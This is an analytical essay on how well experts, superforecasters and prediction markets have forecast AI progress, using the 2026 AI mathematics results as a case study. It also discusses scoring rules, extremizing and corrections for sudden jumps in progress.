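The two questions should have similar answers, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could do every job. Yet in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. Wording affected the date far more than seven years of AI progress did, which suggests most respondents had no firm date in mind.

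It's too early to judge the forecast dates, but the revisions to them are informative. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year, though language models went from producing garbled sentences to writing working code. The date then moved 13 years over the next year, which included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers may have ignored gradual progress until something made it obvious. But AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time, and people who update correctly would also make one large revision after large news.

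*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a reason to have expected better forecasts from experts. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and genomics has been very regular, and experts could use that regularity to make predictions. The paper also notes that researchers expected many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so their forecasts could be checked. Checks so far, on milestones such as writing code and folding laundry, show that some forecasts were too early and others too late.

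### The Metaculus record

Metaculus has collected more AI forecasts than any of these projects. A critic once described its record on yes-or-no questions about AI as "near chance". Metaculus replied that this is true only for a small subset of its questions or under a questionable assumption. Its staff found that the community prediction clearly beat naive rules, and so did a second set of forecasts, which gives more weight to users with good records and then pushes the result away from 50% to correct for known human biases.

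Forecasts can beat a naive rule and still be biased toward its predictions, as the revenue forecasts for 2025 were. Metaculus's tournament of 34 AI questions is more useful for checking for bias, and its forecasts showed none in either direction.

### Direction and size of the errors

The table puts these results together. "Speed" means that forecasters misjudged the pace of steady progress.

| Forecasts | Direction and size of error | Which view it favours |
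|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI | Too low: 9.7% (superforecasters) and 24.6% (experts) on average for what happened | Status quo or speed |
| 2022 tournament, climate technology | Too high: hydrogen 40% to 53% cheaper than it was, carbon capture 32 to 60 times too large | Errors in both directions |
| Survey for 2025, benchmarks | From 20 points too low to 7 too high, about right on average | Errors in both directions |
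| Survey for 2025, revenue | Too low by a factor of 1.9 | Speed |
| Survey for 2025, public concern | Too high by a factor of 3.2 | Errors in both directions |
| Survey for 2025, biological and similar risks | 30% for something that happened | None clearly |
| Panel, programming benchmark | 14% forecast for 2026, 33% reached almost at once | Status quo or speed |
| Panel, time horizon | Most of an eight-month gain within three weeks | Speed |
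| Biosecurity experts | About five years too late | Status quo or speed |
| Metaculus, 34 AI questions | No bias found | Errors in both directions |

When forecasters were wrong about AI capabilities, they mostly underestimated progress, and all of their largest errors were underestimates. Their errors seem balanced only if we also count forecasts about climate technology and public opinion. With those included, forecasters don't seem to have a general habit of expecting too little change, but the AI results deserve more weight in judging whether to trust forecasts of AI capabilities.

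The other two views are harder to separate because both imply forecasts that are too low when progress speeds up. The best evidence comes from cases where we can work out how people made their forecasts. The panel extended a historical growth rate, Cotra started from one and adjusted it upward, and revenue forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple each year. All of them expected large changes, which fits a misjudgment of speed better than a reluctance to expect change. The low forecasts of training budgets in 2022 are the clearest exception, since most of those participants expected budgets to grow not much faster than an ordinary industry.

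None of these projects tested whether people who forecast the trend correctly still give too little probability to a break in it. To test that, organisers would need to ask for both a central forecast and the chance of an extreme result on many questions. The survey for 2025 came closest with its 80% intervals, which were about wide enough on benchmarks. But an 80% interval doesn't show whether a forecaster gives an extreme result a 5% chance or a 0.5% chance.

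Todd judged forecasters more harshly in October 2026, after scoring forecasts against the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but were still too low. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. His ranking is similar to the 2022 tournament's, but his 18 months largely overlap with the period covered by the survey for 2025 and the panel, so he was partly scoring the same events again.

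### A few advances behind many questions

Nearly all of these questions are correlated, and the AI results in the table stem from perhaps three advances. The rapid improvement of large language models after 2021 raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and also caused the surprises in the forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, led to the olympiad gold medal, the 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro and probably the biology results. The faster progress of 2026 lengthened the time horizons. Revenue might count as a fourth, though it came from companies paying for the same improved models.

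If each of the three advances was equally likely to be larger or smaller than forecasters expected, all three would turn out larger one time in eight. That is too often to rule out luck, however many benchmarks each advance affected. With four advances, the chance is one in 16. The size of the errors is also some evidence against luck, since superforecasters' predictions in 2022 were far from the result. But three or four events over four years can't establish that the errors will continue, and AI progress sped up in all of them. Nobody has yet scored a large set of AI forecasts through a period in which progress slowed down.

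More questions about next year's benchmarks would add few independent events for testing forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. A decade of these tournaments would include several distinct advances and perhaps a slowdown.

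The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will get a log score of −0.01 and the experts −0.09. If he has, the scores will be −4.6 and −2.4, and the experts' lead on this question will outweigh small leads for the superforecasters on many others.

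## The mathematics results of 2026 as a test case

Most of the forecasts scored so far concern benchmarks. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and several groups had already made numerical forecasts of when that would happen.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

At the start of 2026, AI had solved only minor open problems. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt rated them about as hard as easy or middling International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Many came from the thousands of questions Paul Erdős left behind. Then on 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Tim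 Gowers would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a smooth start, and the solution shows that they can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the computing cost at $15 million or more and notes that the solution built on an approach by the human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

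On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Almost all the results came from one AI agent with one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

In one of the October papers, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even integers. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, so this result limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x to roughly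 x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, the two limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had checked the proof with several programs by the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November.

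### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, had estimated the odds of this kind of result a year earlier. In August and September 2025, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives an expert median of 60%. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with the top quartile at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

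Forecasters on open platforms expected a similar wait. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* had put the chance at 31%.

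Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were no earlier. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central Metaculus estimate was 2035 only days before the announcement, and that the prominent mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not match the year's best mathematics papers by 2030. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. An AI system must write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals*, without detailed guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing, and Litt will judge the result. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, so he would profit on average only if AI's chance of success was below 25%.

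By February 2026 Litt had changed his mind. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He wrote this when AI was still solving problems at olympiad level, seven months before the Navier–Stokes result. Besiroglu's play-money market on the bet stood at 56% in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026. Neither Litt nor the traders still considered research-level mathematics by AI a remote prospect.

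Litt had also said in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof arrived 16 months later, but his remark fitted the evidence at the time. AI systems had just won gold at a contest where competitors spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem. Litt also said that some of the obstacles to research might soon be overcome.

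### How Dan Mayland reached his numbers

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, explains how he forecast the Millennium question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Mayland began with the rules of the panel's question, under which a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, so Mayland put the probability for 2027 close to zero. He also noted that the institute took seven years after publication to recognise the only earlier solution, Grigori Perelman's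 proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

Mayland then looked for a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since Clay chose them, which suggests about a 4% chance of a solution each year. He thought this overstated the pace, because the problems are about 100 years old on average. One solution in 700 problem-years (seven problems times 100 years) suggests about a 0.9% chance each year that one of the remaining six would be solved.

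| | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution every 25 years | 18% | 46% |
| One solution per 700 problem-years | 4% | 12% |
| Median expert | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 40% | 80% |

The experts' median for 2030 is about what someone would get from the 25-year record without considering AI or the two-year wait. This may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how most of the experts reached their numbers. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was about ten times the base rate he preferred.

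The biggest reason was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was hype, and he was surprised that other panelists hadn't given it more weight. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, since the Navier–Stokes solution came about 20 months after the start of 2025, though from OpenAI. But other dated predictions by leaders of AI companies have been wrong, including one of a million robotaxis in 2020.

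Mayland finished with a *pre-mortem*, in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. A forecaster who believes that should usually raise the forecast, unless an overestimate, though less likely, would be a much larger error.

### Which forecasts were misses

The panel's question has not resolved and may still resolve "no" for 2030. If a journal published the Navier–Stokes solution at the start of 2027, the Clay Institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. If the institute took seven years, as it did with Poincaré, recognition would come in 2034. The institute also hasn't decided how to treat AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI.

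So a forecast of 20% for 2030 could come from someone who saw a 40% chance of a solution in time and a 50% chance that Clay would then recognise it before the deadline. The recognition requirement matters less for 2040. If Clay always acts exactly two years after publication, and a solution is equally likely in every year, the experts' 20% and 60% both imply about a 7% chance of a solution each year, and Mayland's numbers imply 11% to 14%. On these assumptions, the median expert gave roughly a 7% chance to what happened within twelve months. That is low, but some of the events that calibrated forecasters put at 7% will happen.

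Other forecasting questions depend on whether the AI worked alone. The Metaculus question on Millennium problems requires an AI system "operating independently" and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold's market allows people to prompt the AI but not to add mathematical insights. Alpöge says, in an account of the Riemann proof that Mowshowitz quotes, that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. The Navier–Stokes solution relied on a human approach, and people dispute who deserves credit for it. A strict judge could rule that neither result counts. In September 2026, Epoch AI changed its policy on joint human-AI solutions to the unsolved problems it lists, according to its *Open Problems*.

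Some of these forecasts also came from very few people. The Metaculus median for Millennium problems was based on only 17 forecasters. In July 2025, Manifold had two nearly identical markets on the year in which AI would solve a Millennium problem. Traders put the chance of a solution in 2025–2029 at 31% in *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and 55% in the other. That 24-point gap is larger than most of the biases one might try to detect with such a question.

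The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest miss, because the question was when anyone would settle it, with or without AI, and outdated predictions explain only part of the error. But if the chance was the same every day, a median nine years away implies about a 7% chance in the coming year and 0.8% in the next 40 days.

Claude itself did worse. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its answer works out to about 0.5% a year, close to the 0.6% (1/169) that Laplace's rule gives after 167 years of failure. Someone who knew how long people had failed, but nothing about AI, would have given about the same answer. When Claude reviewed its mistakes, it said the largest was not asking why anyone would pose such a question, since people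 are much more likely to do so when a proof has just appeared.

### What outsiders could have known

According to Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude completed the proof on 16 November, four days before the announcement. In between, a few people at Anthropic knew the date while Metaculus still showed 2035. The October results also came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Kuran's point about hidden information applies here, except that a few people held all of it. Outsiders lacked that information, but this did not make them biased.

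But the public had warnings. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. According to Anthropic, an employee who was not a mathematician had told Claude to "take a real stab" and left the mathematics to the model. The October result followed. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues report that Frank Calegari, another mathematician, said no one had imagined proving the result without also proving the full hypothesis.

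People who had thought the partial result was out of reach, or inseparable from the full one, should have revised their forecasts a great deal when it appeared. The Metaculus date moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 in November, but it's hard to say whether that was enough. For comparison, the October release included solutions to 90 (18%) of the problems on a list of 500 leading open problems ranked by AI systems. The Riemann hypothesis is surely harder than a typical problem on that list, so a forecaster might have given the next year's models well under an 18% chance of solving it. The 7% a year implied by Metaculus looks low by this standard but not absurd. Tao's 2050, if it was a median, implies about 3%.

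Aaronson describes a better response in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He pointed to the October result and told the person not to be sure of such things anymore, but gave no date.

### A jump or a steep trend

One way to check for a trend is to compare the share of attempted open problems that AI systems solved. Quanta Magazine reports two results for Google DeepMind, and the October release includes a third.

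| Date (2026) | System | Problems tried | New full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind, using Gemini | 700 | 4 (0.6%) |
| May | Google DeepMind's best agent | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| October | OpenAI's unreleased model | About 4,000 | About 234 (5.9%) |

The share rose by a factor of about 4.5 in the first four months and 2.3 in the next five. That growth is very fast but shows no sudden break. The comparison is rough, because the companies used different systems and budgets. DeepMind also worked through Erdős problems, many of them obscure, while OpenAI chose major problems from across mathematics. The table therefore probably understates the last increase.

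Counts of solved Erdős problems also rose early, and someone who followed the main list could see the change in the spring. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, or between five and six a month. In the few weeks after Christmas, 15 more changed to "solved", and 11 of the solutions credited AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. By late March, AI had helped solve about 50, according to Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* (2026).

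Lists of more important problems gave much less warning. In August 2026 METR published *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, which counts solutions on several such lists. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians settled 13 of the 100 open problems collected by Ben Green, just under two a year. In the first eight months or so of 2026, people and AI systems settled two more and half of another. Even if we count the half as a whole, there would be about a 13% chance of three or more solutions in that period at the old rate. METR called its evidence of faster progress on such lists weak, and these numbers support that assessment.

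METR also saw no acceleration in progress on the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements between 2010 and 2024 had lowered the exponent by 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October, two months after METR's finding, OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, according to Andreas Maier. By AI Impacts' formula, that drop equals about 700 years of progress at the pace since 2010, or about 13 years at the average pace since 1969. Both figures exceed AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

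Progress on the Millennium problems also looks like a jump. Mathematicians solved one between 2000 and August 2026, and then two more were solved within eleven weeks. If solutions came at random once every 25 years, two in the same year would happen about once in 1,300 years. But that estimate assumes the solutions are independent, and these two aren't. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result in OpenAI's October release, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had also worked on Navier–Stokes.

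Mathematics in 2026 resembles the first transatlantic flight, which became possible once steadily improving aircraft were good enough to make the crossing. The list of Millennium problems could show no progress until a system solved one, but solve rates on easier problems were climbing from January. This supports the view that forecasters misjudged speed more than the view that they neglected jumps, but only for forecasters who could have seen the solve rates and known which problems systems would solve next. No one could have predicted, using three data points from two companies, that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in November.

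Another possible explanation, which Häggström cites, is that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected. If so, forecasters misjudged the problem, not AI. Nate Soares, who has long warned about advanced AI, accepted the point but replied that better methods for building AI might also turn out to be "easier than expected".

Forecasts that extended the trend could also be badly wrong. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes, expected at least a million proven conjectures by the end of the year and solutions to about 99% of current questions. Two months later OpenAI's model failed to produce even a partial result on roughly nine-tenths of its 4,000 problems.

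### Revisions after the proofs

The announcement on 20 November sharply changed forecasts for other problems. The largest change was for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The forecast probability of a solution before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction.

A trader who moved from 5% to 50% was reacting to more than the Riemann proof. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

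The prices for different deadlines were harder to defend. Traders gave a 16% chance that someone would settle P versus NP in the 37 days left in 2026, and a 50% chance by the end of 2027. If the chance were the same every day, 16% in 37 days would imply about 85% by the end of 2027, and 50% by then would imply about 6% in the 37 days. Both prices could be right only if a solution was unusually likely in the next few weeks, for example because a company already had one and hadn't announced it. That suspicion wasn't foolish given what had happened in November, but Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high. He had no strong opinion on the price for 2028 and thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

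Massey and Wu's subjects overreacted when signals were noisy and shifts were rare, and a proof of one problem is a noisy signal about whether another will be solved. P versus NP was still open in early December, but that is almost no evidence for or against a forecast that runs to 2028.

Some people revised their views of AI as a whole. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made "a single new discovery". Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason, though the Riemann proof did not come until a week later.

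Patel's revision is sound as far as other fields resemble mathematics. Judging by METR's August figures, they seem to differ. Reported security flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Over the same period, METR found no clear acceleration in most measures of software efficiency, including those for chess programs and solvers for planning problems. Computers can check results in all of these fields, so easy checking alone can't explain why AI sped up discovery in some and not in others. METR suggests that companies may have spent more on searching for security flaws, or may be keeping efficiency gains secret.

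## Whether forecasts should be corrected for sudden change

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low since 2022, so an official who reads that a milestone has a 2% chance this year might want to raise that to 5% or 10%. Whether this would improve the forecast depends partly on what the forecaster stood to gain by getting a small probability right.

### What the scores reward

A forecaster who says q when the true chance is p pays the usual bias penalty of (q − p)² in expected Brier score. The cost in expected log score is

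Log cost = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

| True chance | Stated chance | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 49% | 45% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |

A forecast of 45% for a 49% risk and a forecast of 1% for a 5% risk are both four percentage points too low, so they have the same Brier penalty. But a planner would hardly notice the first error, while a planner who relied on the 1% forecast would prepare for a fifth of the real risk. The log penalty for the second error is about 13 times as high as for the first.

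Jewson (2018) gives a starker example in *The problem with the Brier score*. When an event happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better Brier score than one who always says 25%. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score.

The Brier score is proper, so saying 10% would still beat both, but getting small probabilities right improves the score very little. Research that moves a forecast from 1% to a correct 5% improves the expected score by 0.0016, while moving another from 50% to a correct 60% improves it by 0.01. Forecasters who want a good Brier score therefore have more reason to research the second question. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* simulates a 100-question tournament in which someone who knows every true probability has an expected total of 16.75. Ten of the questions have a true chance of 5%, and saying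 1% on all ten would worsen that total by only 0.016.

Prizes for the top ranks make this worse. On those ten questions, there is a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 1% beats the one who said 5%. Switching to the log score makes the loss larger when an event does happen, but the forecaster who said 1% still wins 60% of the time. To reward honest small probabilities, organisers have to base prizes on the score rather than the ranking.

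Yes-or-no questions also leave out how far a result goes past a threshold. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared the Brier score with a measure that adds up squared errors over every possible threshold. Their forecasters were AI models predicting the course of a strategy game. At long range, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions and worse on the full range of outcomes. They detected that quantities were growing and set the top of their ranges far too high for the cases in which growth stopped. A tournament that asked only yes-or-no questions would have ranked the more capable models higher. The same scoring problem applies to human forecasters.

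### Pushing averages away from 50%

Organisers who average many forecasts often *extremize* the result, which means pushing it away from 50%, toward 0% or 100%. They do so because forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would say 93%. The usual adjustment is

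adjusted odds = (average odds)^a

In this example, the right value of a is 3. If all three people had seen the same evidence, the right value would be 1, which leaves the average unchanged.

There is good evidence that extremizing helps with ordinary political questions. Satopää and colleagues (2014) cite a study in which it improved averaged forecasts of international events. But *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that someone has to choose *a*, the degree of extremizing, and the best value for past questions may not suit new ones. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when organisers should instead make the average less extreme.

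For rare events, extremizing can push a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose three forecasters start from a base rate of 2%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't. Each then forecasts 7.5%. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would forecast 57%. But the formula above, again with a set to 3, turns the average of 7.5% into 0.05%. The formula lowers any forecast below 50%, even when all the forecasters have raised theirs from the base rate, as they did here.

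*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes a more precise form of extremizing that pushes the average away from a prior probability instead of toward the nearest extreme:

adjusted odds = prior odds × (average odds / prior odds)^a

With a prior of 2%, this gives the correct 57%. The choice of prior can matter for less rare events too. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) uses 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 events, of which 23 (19%) happened. An average forecast of 30% for one of these events goes down if organisers push it away from 50% and up if they push it away from 19%.

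Pushing low averages down may still be right for most questions, since crowds often give unlikely events too much probability, as Le found for long-range market prices. For AI, organisers would first have to agree on a prior, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about the prior. Until organisers agree on one, a reader who sees a very low combined forecast of an AI breakthrough should check whether anyone extremized it and also look at the original average.

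### Asking people about small probabilities

A stated probability of 2% may not mean much even without any adjustment, because asking about an unlikely event can change the answer. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked about them.

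In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes how it asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. They first said 5%. When the institute asked the same people again after showing them eight or ten rare events with their true probabilities, the median fell to one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

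Neither answer is obviously right. When the researchers removed the lowest of the example probabilities, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have had no number in mind and only meant that the risk was very small. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that people asked about rare dangers don't necessarily separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be. If so, the first answers could also be misleading, because part of the 5% could express how bad extinction would be.

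Comparisons can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of being killed by lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of one in 50,000. This was only one guess, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether such comparisons help on average. By 2024, a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but it included only a few hundred people.

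Experienced forecasters seem to judge small probabilities better than the public does. Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote a study of forecasts from geopolitical tournaments, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events. Precision would not have helped there if forecasters' small probabilities were mostly noise. AI forecasts also involve less extreme probabilities than forecasts of extinction, since people usually disagree over whether a breakthrough has a 2% or a 10% chance. Organisers could offer forecasters comparisons with similar probabilities, such as the 12% chance that a country's output falls in a given year.

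Forecasts of distant or unprecedented events also can't be scored soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose also rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' judgments. Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in which people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people who were not paid for accuracy. But this method can't correct a bias that superforecasters share. If they lean toward the status quo on AI, anyone paid to match them will earn more by leaning the same way.

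### Building a jump into the forecast

Forecasters who worry about neglecting jumps can work out the trend and the jump separately, then combine them. Let j be the chance of a jump before the deadline:

chance of milestone = (1 − j) × chance if the trend holds + j × chance after a jump

Suppose a jump has an 8% chance of happening, and a milestone has a 2% chance of being reached if the trend holds and a 50% chance after a jump. The combined forecast is 0.92 × 2% + 0.08 × 50%, or about 5.8%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the possibility of a jump, so a forecaster who only extended the trend would give 2%, about a third of the combined forecast.

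The result depends heavily on j. The table shows what happens if the true value is 8% but the forecaster assumes something else.

| Assumed chance of a jump | Forecast | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.0015 | 0.025 |
| 4% | 3.9% | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 8% | 5.8% | none | none |
| 16% | 9.7% | 0.0015 | 0.010 |
| 30% | 16.4% | 0.0112 | 0.052 |

A forecaster who assumes twice the true jump rate does no worse than one who ignores jumps, and does better on the log score. But assuming a 30% jump rate brings a penalty more than seven times as large as ignoring jumps does on the Brier score, and about twice as large on the log score. A rough guess at the jump rate is better than none if it is within a factor of two, but a guess that is far too high is worse than extrapolating the trend.

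Forecasters can easily guess too high if they combine the chance of a small break with the effect of a large one. A chance of 10% to 30% a year is defensible for breaks worth months or a few years of progress, but not for much larger jumps. A small break would not raise a milestone's probability from 2% to 50%. If a break with a 20% chance raised it only to 5%, the combined forecast would be 2.6%, close to the 2% from the trend alone. Forecasters must also remove past jumps before fitting the trend. A trend fitted to data that includes those jumps already reflects their average effect, so adding j would count it twice.

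### The case against raising every forecast

Unlike a rule such as "triple every low forecast", a mixture can take account of what is known about each question. Such a rule would catch more jumps but also raise more false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues give rough, hypothetical figures for this trade-off among superforecasters. The table applies them to 1,000 possible jumps, of which 50 happen.

| Share of real jumps flagged | Share of non-events flagged | Jumps caught | False alarms |
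|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 25 | 152 |
| 84% | 50% | 42 | 475 |
| 99% | 90% | About 50 | 855 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 19 false alarms for each additional jump caught, and moving from the second to the third adds about 50. These figures are probably too low for AI jumps, many of which are rarer than the events in superforecasters' tournaments. To catch half the jumps, ordinary forecasters would have to accept false alarms on 31% of non-events instead of 16%. Raising every forecast catches more jumps but also produces more false alarms. To catch more jumps without more false alarms, forecasters need better information or methods.

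Different kinds of question also need different corrections. Forecasters have often underestimated what AI can do and how much money it earns, but overestimated how quickly it will replace workers. Raising all three forecasts would improve the first two and make the third worse.

Forecasters may also fix the bias themselves, and readers who keep correcting for it will then overshoot. Suppose forecasters used to say 2% when the true probability was 6%, so readers learned to triple their numbers. If the forecasters notice and start saying 6%, readers who still triple will believe 18%. Their error will be 12 percentage points instead of the original 4, and the Brier penalty for it will be nine times as large. This could happen soon, because superforecasters have already raised their expectations of AI, and traders appear to have overreacted to the Riemann proof.

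### When the costs are unequal

The best reply to these objections is that a missed jump can do more harm than a false alarm. A government that needs four years to prepare for a dangerous capability would waste money if the capability never came, but could face disaster if it came before the government was ready.

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish a yes-or-no prediction from an exposure, where the gain or loss depends on how large the event is. Taleb describes a trader who predicted that the market would rise but bet that it would fall. The two positions were consistent. If the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 15%, a rise is more likely, but the average change is a fall of 0.6%.

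The gap between the two is widest for quantities with *fat tails*, where extreme values are rare but can be enormous. For many such quantities, the chance of exceeding a large threshold K is roughly proportional to K^(−α), and the average size of the events that exceed it is

K × α / (α − 1)

With α at 3, events that pass the threshold average 1.5 times its size. With α at 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, they average 7.7 times its size. If a quantity follows a bell curve, events that pass a high threshold are on average barely larger than the threshold. So two forecasters can agree on the chance that an epidemic will kill at least a million people and disagree several-fold about the expected deaths. Nobody has shown that harm from AI follows a power law, but the difference between the chance of an accident and the expected loss matters even if it doesn't. A 5% chance of an accident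 that costs $60 billion is a bigger expected loss than a 10% chance of one that costs $20 billion, although the second would look worse if forecasters were asked only whether each accident will happen.

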